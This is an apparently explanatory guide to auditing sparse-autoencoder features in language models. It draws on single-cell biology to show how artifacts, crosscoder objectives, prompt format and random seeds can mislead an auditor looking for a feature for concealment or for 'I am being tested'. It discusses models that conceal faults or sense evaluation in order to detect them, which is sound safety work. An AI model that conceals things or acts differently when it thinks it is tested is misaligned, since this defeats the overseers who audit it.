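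Human tissue can react similarly. Marsh and colleagues divided tissue from brain surgery in two, froze one half at once and the other after six hours, and found a stress pattern in the microglia of the delayed half. A follow-up study in mice, *A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics*, looked for such artifacts in other types of brain cell. It combined the drugs with more careful preparation to reduce the artifacts.

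This is a good model for an audit because Marsh and colleagues varied the suspected cause directly. They could not have identified the artifact just by looking at the cluster, which had plausible markers and good quality scores.

### Where features can pick up artifacts

The table lists some likely sources of false features in a language model, with a check for each. The parallels with biology are inferences. Like tissue digestion, a prompt template is part of the procedure and can change what researchers measure. Averaging activations over a whole reply can create something like a doublet, because a reply that apologises in one sentence and conceals a fault in the next will look like a single mixed case.

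| Source | How it could mislead the auditor | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary's training text | Most of the text is sales chats, so the entry covers only concealment in sales | Train another dictionary on different text and look for the same feature |
| Prompt template | The feature responds to the markers between the user's and the model's turns | Run the same replies with and without the template, and run the template around neutral text |
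| Length | Concealing replies are longer | Compare replies of the same length |
| Language | Most of the concealing replies are in English and most of the honest ones are not | Translate both groups |
| Always-active features | The feature tracks a token's position and is stronger late in a reply | Plot its activity against position |
| Training objective | The penalty favours a misleading way of dividing the activations | Change the objective, and test the direction on the activations themselves |

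Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, offer a simple first check for artifacts of the training text. They trained SAEs separately on two collections of immune cells and recorded which cells activated each entry. They called an entry tissue-specific if at least 70% of those cells came from one tissue, and used a similar category for entries specific to one patient. They did not classify entries activated by fewer than 100 cells. An auditor can do the same with websites, templates or languages, but should compare the result with each source's share of the whole collection. If sales chats make up 70% of the text, an entry that activates at random will also reach the cutoff.

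A second dictionary is a stronger check but harder to interpret, because SAEs often learn different features even when only the random initialization or the settings change (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025). The auditor already needs a second training run on the original text to compare dictionary sizes, and that run can also serve as a baseline for this check.

Always-active features are easy to misread because they often carry real information. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified features that track how far a token is from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence, which a model needs for tasks such as predicting when a sentence will end. But if concealing replies average 200 tokens and honest replies average 80, a feature whose activation grows with position will be more active in the concealing replies. Comparing only the first 80 tokens of each reply would show that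 the difference comes from length.

Translation needs its own control because it changes the wording as well as the language. If a feature weakens when the auditor translates English replies into German, the auditor can translate the German back into English and measure the feature again. If the feature stays weak, the rewording probably explains the change. If it recovers, it may well depend on the language.

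When the auditor has no particular suspicion, another method from Claye and colleagues may help. They took a cell that activated an entry, found the most similar cells that did not, and replaced one gene's value at a time to see how far the entry's activity fell. With text, the auditor could find the most similar reply that doesn't activate the feature and copy its greeting, layout or closing line into the reply that does, one at a time. If changing the greeting removes most of the feature's activity, "concealment" is a poor label.

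### A method that labeled shared features as unique

An auditor may want to know which features a model gained in finetuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, for example. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. For each piece of text, entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j$, but it has a separate direction for each model:

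$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

An entry whose base direction has zero length plays no part in rebuilding the base model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most such entries could be products of the training objective. Researchers had earlier suggested that these entries stand for concepts the model acquired in finetuning.

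They trained a crosscoder on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, and compared the lengths of each entry's two directions with the usual measure:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and a value of 1 means that the base direction has vanished. By this measure, 3,176 of the 73,728 entries were "chat-only", with values of at least 0.9. But the standard crosscoder's loss includes a penalty on both lengths:

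$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty can cause two errors. The first, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, is the removal of a weaker direction that should be there. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.7 in the base model, and the loss adds this penalty to the squared errors. If $f_j$ is 1, the length that minimizes the loss for each direction is $\lambda/2$ less than the true strength, or zero if that would be negative. With a heavy penalty of $\lambda = 1.4$, the chat direction has length 0.3 and the base direction has length 0. The measure is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.65.

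The other error is latent decoupling, in which a shared concept gets two entries. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared entry incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. Separate entries for the base and chat models incur the same total penalty, $\lambda + \lambda$, and rebuild the activations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and if it produces separate ones, the chat model's entry makes the concept look chat-only.

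To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes an entry's chat direction, multiplies it by the entry's strengths, and finds the scale $\beta$ that brings the result closest to the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and calculates the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction of length 0.3 must be scaled by about 2.33 to match the base model and 3.33 to match the chat model. The resulting ratio of 0.7 is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model, even though the crosscoder gave the base model a direction of length zero. Minder and colleagues could also tell the two errors apart,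 because shrinkage leaves the concept in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other entries rebuilt.

To repair the method, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK's limit on the number of active entries. A shared entry counts once towards this limit, while two separate entries count twice, so the limit favors sharing. Nothing now pushes short directions towards zero. The table shows how many entries each version attributed to the finetuned model alone, and how many of those were false (a ratio above 0.6).

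| Finetuned model | Original: unique entries | Original: false | BatchTopK: unique entries | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

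To check that BatchTopK wasn't just finding less, Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 highest-ranked entries from each Gemma chat crosscoder. Under a strict cutoff of 0.2, BatchTopK had 301 entries specific to the chat model, compared with 13 in the original. They then added entries' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the upper half of the BatchTopK ranking closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the lower half. In the original crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower. When they ranked the original entries by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half came close to the BatchTopK result, so an auditor who already has a crosscoder can probably make much of it usable without retraining.

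The repaired version also shows why auditors shouldn't dismiss every feature that depends on the template. About 40% of its chat-only entries were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Minder and colleagues found that using the chat model's activations at those tokens alone brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as using the more chat-specific half of the entries did. Much of what distinguishes the chat model therefore seems to be computed at those tokens. A feature on template tokens may be real, so the auditor has to check whether it changes with the content of the conversation or appears in any text with a template.

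The training text may have mattered as well. Another team trained a crosscoder for the same two models on text without the chat template, and only 265 of its 16,384 entries (1.6%) were labeled chat-only. The figure was 4.3% in the original crosscoder from Minder and colleagues, who suggest the missing template as one possible reason for the difference. But the other team's dictionary was also much smaller, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

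### Separating content from format

Marsh and colleagues could vary digestion and drugs independently, and an auditor can do the same with content and format. Suppose a feature has the label "I am being tested". It is active on 80% of exam questions and 5% of ordinary user chats, which looks like strong support. But exam questions also have a distinctive layout, often with numbered options. The auditor therefore rewrites the exam questions as casual messages and the user chats as exam questions, with these invented results:

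| | Exam format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Exam content | 80% | 8% |
| Chat content | 76% | 5% |

The effect of format is the average of the first column minus the average of the second:

$$\frac{80 + 76}{2} - \frac{8 + 5}{2} = 71.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The effect of content is the average of the first row minus the average of the second:

$$\frac{80 + 8}{2} - \frac{76 + 5}{2} = 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

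With 200 independent texts in each cell of the table, the 95% interval for the effect of content runs from about −1 to 8 points, so content may have no effect. Almost all of the original 75-point difference came from the format.

A feature that follows the multiple-choice format could still represent "I am being tested", because the model may infer from the layout that someone is testing it. The auditor can investigate this by stating the purpose in the prompt. For example, a user could paste in a multiple-choice question and explain that it is their child's homework, or a casual chat could begin with a notice that it is part of an evaluation. If the feature follows these statements, the label remains plausible. If it follows the layout regardless, "exam format" is the safer name, although the model may not have believed the statements.

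*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The original probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova selected requests with a similar spread of lengths to the questions. A second probe learned from all four kinds of text. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as an evaluation.

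| Text | Original probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text standing in for evaluations | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The original probe clearly tracked the layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so style does not explain the result. But the language model that did the rewriting sometimes filled in an answer, which introduced a new artifact. Before Devbunova removed those answers, the original probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. An auditor should read a sample of the rewrites and, as Marsh and colleagues did with their drugs, test whether the rewriting alone changes the feature.

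The second probe's success is weaker evidence. The conversational "evaluations" were opening lines from a set of dialogues, which Devbunova describes as an approximation. These lines would give a model little indication that it was being tested, which could explain the original probe's 0%. The second probe was trained and tested on text from the same collections, so it may have learned to recognise where the text came from. A fairer test would use conversational evaluations from a new source.

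The exact wording of a prompt can greatly change the direction found for a concept, even when the content and layout stay fixed. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired six ways to announce an evaluation with six ways to suggest ordinary use, then put identical tasks inside all 36 combinations. For each combination, the difference between the average activations gave a direction for "being evaluated". Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37.

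The wording also changed the conclusions. Across four sizes of one model, larger models appeared to distinguish evaluations better with 21 of the 36 wordings and worse with the other 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of comparisons between the models was 0.018 with one wording and one set of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it to only 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël also found that a direction with no information about evaluation, much like a null candidate, could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores from the text's surface form alone.

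Matching the prompts in each pair therefore helps but isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic that differed only in their wording about evaluation or ordinary use. This makes the probe less likely to pick up an unrelated feature, but Noël kept the tasks identical and the directions still changed with the wording. An auditor with time for 400 prompts will probably learn more from 20 tasks worded 20 ways each than from 400 tasks worded one way.

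### When correction can't help, or does harm

A statistical correction can separate two causes only if they sometimes occur apart. Suppose a feature's average activity is 6 in concealing replies, all from invented scenarios, and 2 in honest replies, all from real chats. Let $C$ be 1 if a reply conceals something and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S$ be 1 if it comes from an invented scenario and 0 if it comes from a real chat. A simple model of the activity is

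$$\text{activity} = 2 + bC + sS$$

$C$ and $S$ are always equal here, so the data show only that $b + s = 4$. Concealment could account for all of the difference, half of it or none, and collecting ten times as many replies from the same sources would not settle which. The auditor also needs honest replies from invented scenarios and concealing replies from real chats. If there are only five of each, any correction depends almost entirely on those ten replies.

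Artifacts can also be stronger in the group that researchers want to study. In *Ambient RNAs removal of cortex-specific snRNA-seq reveals Apoe+ microglia/macrophage*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) narrowed the neck arteries of mice and found more ambient RNA in their brains than in those of mice given a sham operation. Most of it came from damaged neurons. Researchers who compared the two groups without correcting for ambient RNA could therefore mistake leaked RNA for a response to the injury. Similarly, prompts that induce concealment may need longer instructions than honest ones, in which case prompt length would differ between the groups the auditor is comparing.

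Removing an artifact can also remove a real difference. If the auditor subtracts each source's average activity in the example above, both groups will average 0, even if concealment caused the whole difference. Marsh and colleagues warn that subtracting a stress pattern, or deleting the cells that show it, can distort real biological states. For example, either method would affect the rare microglia that share *Ccl3* and *Ccl4* with the artifact. Marsh and colleagues preferred to prevent the artifact with drugs, and the auditor can do the equivalent by writing balanced scenarios from the start.

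Correction can still work well when it can be checked independently. In the blood samples, Arora and colleagues used a program that reduced the average activity of antibody genes in other cells from 0.47 to 0.07 but left it unchanged in B cells and plasma cells, where it belonged. In the brain data, removing ambient RNA revealed a rare but real cell type that most earlier studies had missed. An auditor can check a correction the same way, using a well-established feature. For example, a correction for language is removing too much if it also stops the French feature from responding to French.

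A model that conceals something may write a longer and vaguer reply to avoid the question, so matching replies on length would leave out the most typical cases of concealment and keep the unusually short ones. The auditor should report the comparison both with and without matching. If the feature separates the replies only when they aren't matched, it could be tracking either concealment or length. To find out which, the auditor needs scenarios that ask for the same fixed length in both kinds of reply.

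## Checking that the feature returns when the dictionary is retrained

A candidate can pass every check on text, format and length and still depend on the random numbers that the dictionary started from. A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. Many different dictionaries have a low loss, so two runs with the same model and text can produce different dictionaries. To test for this, the auditor retrains the dictionary with a new seed and looks for the concealment entry there. The closest equivalent in biology is probably a technical replicate, in which a laboratory measures the same sample twice. Both checks can show that a result isn't an accident of one run, but not that it holds in other tissue or other models.

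### Same text, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so entry 500 in one need not correspond to entry 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs entries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity.

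Paulo and Belrose paired the entries once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama-3-8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared.

Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a second model used it to predict where the entry would be active. The entry it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer, often non-English words. A single run can therefore miss a concept that another run finds. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries still had no match in any of the other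 eight dictionaries. An auditor who finds no sign of concealment in one dictionary might find it in another trained with a different seed.

Published dictionaries can save the auditor some training, but only if their seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed explains some of the agreement other researchers had found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

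### Measuring how often a feature comes back

One rerun gives only a yes or a no for each entry. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries to estimate a rate. They used layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 entries per dictionary, 64 of them active at a time, and a billion tokens of web text in the same order for every run. They chose one dictionary as the anchor and checked the other $N = 95$ for each of its entries. If $e_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of entry $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of entry $j$ in rerun $k$, the estimated reappearance rate is

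$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if rerun $k$ has at least one direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and 0 otherwise. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.04, so 0.7 is a strict cutoff. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, this rule can match two anchor entries to the same direction, but both methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features.

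Gerasimov and colleagues called an entry stable if it returned in at least 95% of the reruns and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable, and on average an entry returned in about 75% of the reruns. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder. They also vary a great deal between models. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of the same size, 1% of entries were unstable, while in one large Pythia-160M dictionary 47% were, so an auditor can't assume that a rate from one dictionary applies to another.

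As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

Unstable entries often responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tor", and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable entries. Descriptions of stable entries more often mentioned phrases or grammar, such as the phrase "no longer". Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable entries from unstable ones with 88% accuracy. A description that mentions spelling is therefore a reason to run this check early.

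To see how much the entries matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some to zero, rebuilt the activations, and put the result back into GPT-2. Stable entries were active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable entry removed in the other condition. Removing many unstable entries made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse and raised the model's prediction error modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage.

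They also repeated the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries fell sharply over a wide range of similarity cutoffs, yet many entries' descriptions still scored highly, much as Heap and colleagues had found. This result is the best reason to include reruns in an audit, because the reruns detected a failure that the usual test of a label missed.

### Why a feature that doesn't return need not be noise

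In the toy model with French, recipes and apologies, two runs can learn different dictionaries without either being wrong. The model's three directions lie on a circle, 120 degrees apart. A second run might learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, which are $(0.5, 0.87)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$. Each is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the first dictionary, so the cosine similarity is 0.5 and no entry has a match.

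The rotated directions match the activations of texts that contain two concepts at equal strength, such as a French recipe. The original dictionary is better for texts with one concept, and the rotated one is better for texts with two. If both kinds of text are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same loss, and the random seed determines which one training produces. Both sets of directions still span the same subspace, in this case a plane, which contains every point that combinations of the directions can reach.

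Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 coordinates and 100 known directions. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. Across seeds, the dictionaries recovered the unrestricted directions almost every time, but the reappearance rate for those in the plane was only about 25%. Still, the subspace that the dictionaries learned for this group was clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance.

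The unstable entries in GPT-2 behaved similarly. The main subspace of the unstable entries in one run accounted for the unstable entries of other runs almost as well as it did for its own. But this subspace is large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, was 59–65% of the available 768, or roughly 450–500, compared with about 80% for stable entries. An auditor learns very little from knowing that a concept lies somewhere in 450 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

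An auditor needs a much smaller subspace, and the family of related entries from the search for fragments is a natural place to look for one. The following check is a proposal. The auditor repeats the search for the family in each new dictionary, then measures how much of the new family lies in the subspace of the old one. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the new directions, each of length 1, and $P$ projects a direction onto the old subspace, the overlap is

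$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Pe_i\|^2$$

The overlap is 100% if the new directions lie entirely inside the old subspace. For random directions, the average overlap is the subspace's dimension divided by that of the whole space. With five entries in GPT-2, this average is 5/768, or about 0.7%, so an overlap of 80% would be striking. With a subspace of 500 dimensions, the average is 65%, and an overlap of 80% would mean much less. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so the auditor should also measure the overlap between families for unrelated concepts.

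Suppose the concealment entry returns in only two of nine reruns, but its family spans nearly the same five-dimensional subspace every time. The auditor can then report that this subspace reliably appears. If tests on new text support it, the auditor can also report that activations within the subspace differ between concealing and honest replies. These results don't justify claiming that the original entry's direction represents concealment, or treating that entry's inactivity as a sign of honesty.

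A large component in the subspace also doesn't show which concept is present. In the toy model, a French text and a recipe text of equal strength have equally large components in the plane. If the family's subspace also covers reassurance, honest and concealing replies could both have large components in it. The auditor could train a simple classifier on the five coordinates to separate them, but its direction would come from the labelled replies instead of the dictionary, and it would need its own validation.

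### Rare concepts and lack of data

Unstable entries in GPT-2 were active at 0.18% of token positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that entries no other seed reproduced tended to be the least active, although some were active quite often. Concepts that matter for safety may be far rarer. If the model conceals something at one token position in 10 million, a billion training tokens contain only 100 examples, while an average unstable entry in GPT-2 was active about 1.8 million times. An entry for concealment could easily fail to return because the dictionary had too few examples to learn it reliably.

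A theory from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, makes the role of frequency more precise. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, and show that a dictionary too small for all of them tends to recover the most common ones. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, let $p_{(j)}$ be the frequency of the $j$th most common atom, and let $M$ be the number of atoms. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ entries is certain to recover atom $i$ if

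$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_{(j)}$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary, and $C$ is a constant. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so an atom ten times rarer needs a dictionary about ten times larger before the guarantee covers it. The guarantee also requires a suitable number of active entries, and any two atoms must sometimes occur apart. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

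Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries, and common features were more likely to persist. They therefore expect larger dictionaries to recover a growing number of stable features. Paulo and Belrose found instead that two dictionaries agreed less as both grew. The results may be compatible, because a larger dictionary can keep the common entries and add many rare ones. Two large dictionaries could then agree on the common entries but differ on the rare ones, which would probably include any entry for concealment.

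In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the amount of training data affects whether entries return. They trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Under a strict rule like that of Paulo and Belrose, the share of matching entries rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. The dictionaries trained on less text rebuilt activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token dictionary, so good reconstruction does not indicate that a given entry will return.

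The auditor needs a similarity cutoff as well as a matching algorithm, because the algorithm always pairs each entry with another, even when no good match exists. In the same experiments, one pair had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Its entry from a run on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, while the other responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both entries responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

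If a feature for something common, such as French text, doesn't return, that is good evidence against it. The evidence is much weaker if the feature is for something rare. The masking experiment doesn't change this, because it measures average effects on ordinary text. A feature that is active 100 times in a billion tokens will hardly affect the average, even if it determines what the model does in those 100 places.

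The auditor can try adding many concealing scenarios to the training text and using the same enriched text for every run. This may give the dictionary enough examples, but none of these studies tested this on a rare safety concept. The auditor also has to vary the format of the scenarios and keep them out of the test text, or the dictionary may learn an entry for the scenarios themselves.

### How much a run of successes proves

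If an entry's true reappearance rate is $p$ and the seeds are independent, the chance that it returns in all of $n$ reruns is $p^n$. The lowest rate that the data support at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record 5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the entry returns in all nine reruns, this lower bound is about 0.72. The auditor can therefore claim that the entry returns at least 72% of the time, but not that it almost always returns. At a rate of 72%, another team that trained one dictionary would have a 28% chance of missing it.

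| Reruns, all successful | Lowest rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 59 | 95% |

Showing that the entry returns at least 95% of the time takes 59 reruns without a miss, or 93 with one miss. If the entry never returns in nine reruns, its true return rate could still be as high as 28%.

Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per dictionary. At that rate, nine reruns take about 108 hours and 59 take about 700. Nine seems reasonable when the feature is one of several pieces of evidence. If a verdict depends on that feature alone, even 59 would be worth running, provided the feature has already passed the quicker tests.

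These figures hold only if the auditor chooses the dictionary entry and the matching rule before retraining. An auditor who trains ten dictionaries and then picks a candidate that appears in all of them has used those dictionaries to find the feature, and needs to train new ones to test it.

Even if the feature returns in every run, that also can't rule out errors that the training objective favours. Every seed may well produce the same blended entry for French and recipes, for example, or the same absorption. Only the earlier checks on boundaries and artifacts can reveal these errors, because retraining can expose only those that vary with the seed.

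### Making dictionaries more stable

Some dictionary designs are less sensitive to the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 entries. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active entries.

| Design | Average active entries | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
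|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The standard ReLU design is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU seems the best compromise. With 93 active entries, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable entries.

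Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often across them. After about 2 million tokens of further training, the combined dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its descriptions scored slightly better (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did somewhat worse on two tests that remove concepts. The extra training also made some of the chosen entries less stable.

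Pooling requires several training runs, though a modest number was enough to make most of the selected entries stable. The greater danger for an audit is that pooling discards entries that rarely return, and one of these might represent concealment. An auditor who uses a pooled dictionary should therefore also search the discarded entries. Pooling selects entries because they returned in those runs, so the same runs can't be used to test whether they return.

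In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to the loss. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the share of live entries that three seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the entries died, meaning that their weights shrank to almost nothing, so the number of shared entries grew much less than the percentages suggest. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 entries survived, so about 600 were shared, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty.

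Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective size, but they didn't compare the penalized dictionary with an ordinary one that was small from the start. Steering with the surviving entries succeeded in 13% of trials instead of 6%, but they counted only entries with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 live entries they sampled from the penalized dictionary had none. For an auditor, the penalty has a similar drawback to pooling, because removing weakly used entries may remove the rare ones first.

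### Using neurons instead

A neuron is part of the model, so an auditor who repeats the analysis will always find the same one. This removes the seed problem and makes the recent case for neurons attractive even to someone who doubts its broader claims.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion in what neurons detect to their roles growing in small steps. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that 90% of neurons have one main role, but warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation is counted and what is regarded as a single thing. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

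*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides more systematic evidence from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and telling concealment from an open refusal would be much harder. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

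The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a large model therefore has more neurons to examine, though this doesn't show that the individual neurons are hard to understand.

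Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. If concealment is also spread across many neurons, the auditor has to choose a group of them, and that choice needs the same protection against chance matches as the choice of a dictionary entry.

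Neurons can also have misleading labels. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the fourth Gospel. But an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

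Searching neurons requires no extra training, so an auditor can do it alongside any dictionary. If a few neurons separate concealing from honest replies as well as an unstable dictionary entry does, the auditor can test those neurons and drop the entry. Otherwise, the auditor still needs the dictionary and has to do the retraining runs.

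## Repeating the finding on other data and in other models

Even if a candidate reappears in every retrained dictionary, all the evidence comes from one model, and usually from replies that one team wrote. Repeating the finding on other data and in other models can show whether it depends on that model or those replies. Biologists had to work out how to recognise the same cell type in another laboratory's data, how many datasets are enough, and which part of a finding has to repeat. Auditors face an extra difficulty, because a model can have a concept that no other model would be expected to have.

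### Recognising a cell type in another laboratory's data

Laboratories often name their clusters differently, so the names alone rarely show whether two of them found the same types. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, introduced MetaNeighbor, which tests whether the labels from some datasets can pick out the right cells in another. It measures the similarity between every pair of cells from their gene activity, hides the labels of one dataset, and scores each cell in it by how much of its total similarity goes to labelled cells of the type in question. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between cells $i$ and $j$, the score is

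$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{type}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

For example, if a cell has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the labelled neurons, and its similarities to all cells add up to 2.5, its score for "neuron" is 1.7/2.5, or 0.68.

The method then uses the hidden labels to calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cell of the type scores higher than a randomly chosen cell of another type. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three neurons score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other cells score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a neuron with another cell, and the neuron scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

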